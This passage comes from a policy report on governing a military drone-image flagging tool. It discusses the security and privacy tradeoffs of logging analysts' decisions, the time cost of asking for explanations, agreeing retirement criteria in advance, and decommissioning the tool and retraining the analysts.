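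Such detailed logs would be valuable to an enemy because they show where drones have flown, which vehicles the tool misses and when analysts are overloaded. Sending data to remote storage, as the toolkit suggests, helps preserve evidence if a drone is lost, but the connection gives attackers another target. The ministry can keep the full record on a separate, restricted system and send other units only a short warning, such as "wrong flags on lorries in low sun, version 3". The independent assessor should still have access to the underlying records to judge whether the warning is complete.

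Logs also let managers watch their staff. A supervisor who can rank analysts by speed may push them to confirm flags without thinking, and one who can see every rejection may question the people who reject most. The AutoPractices Project warns that documentation alone does not reduce risk, and that people are less likely to report problems where an organisation discourages honest feedback. Supervisors could therefore receive results only for the whole unit, while only instructors see individual results, for training. Investigators could identify an analyst after a serious incident, under a written rule that staff know in advance. Collecting no individual records would protect privacy better, but it would make it harder to show that an analyst had too little time or training.

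Automatic logging takes almost none of the analyst's time, but written explanations take a lot. If she spent 20 seconds explaining each decision, 1,000 flags would add more than five and a half hours to about 17 hours of review. Asking for reasons only when she rejects a flag would take about 20 minutes, but it would discourage rejection. Asking her to explain a random one in 20 of all decisions would take about 17 minutes and would not favor either accepting or rejecting flags. The ministry also needs staff to read the records. Uber recorded its operators but seldom watched the recordings, so a smaller log that someone reviews every week may protect people better than a complete one that nobody reads.

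### Retiring the system

The AutoPractices Project recommends that a panel of military, legal, political, technical and other experts compare the results of a system's use with the original risk assessment. The panel would then record whether the organisation can keep using the system or should update, pause or discontinue it. For the image-flagging tool, grounds for retiring it might include two failed reassessments in a row, a fault that the developers cannot explain, or a change in the commander's needs. The ministry should agree on these grounds before the tool enters service, because officials who have come to depend on it will find reasons to keep it.

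A named official should then remove the tool from every unit, including copies inside other systems, and tell everyone who receives its flags that it has been withdrawn. The ministry should keep the logs and a secured copy of the model for as long as investigators may need them. Before developers reuse the images or the analysts' decisions to train a successor, they should trace where the data came from and remove known errors. Confirmed flags remain in the intelligence picture after the software is removed, so each one needs a label giving the version that produced it and a deadline for rechecking it.

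The analysts will also need time to prepare. If they have spent two years judging machine-drawn boxes, they should practise searching unmarked images before the ministry switches the tool off.
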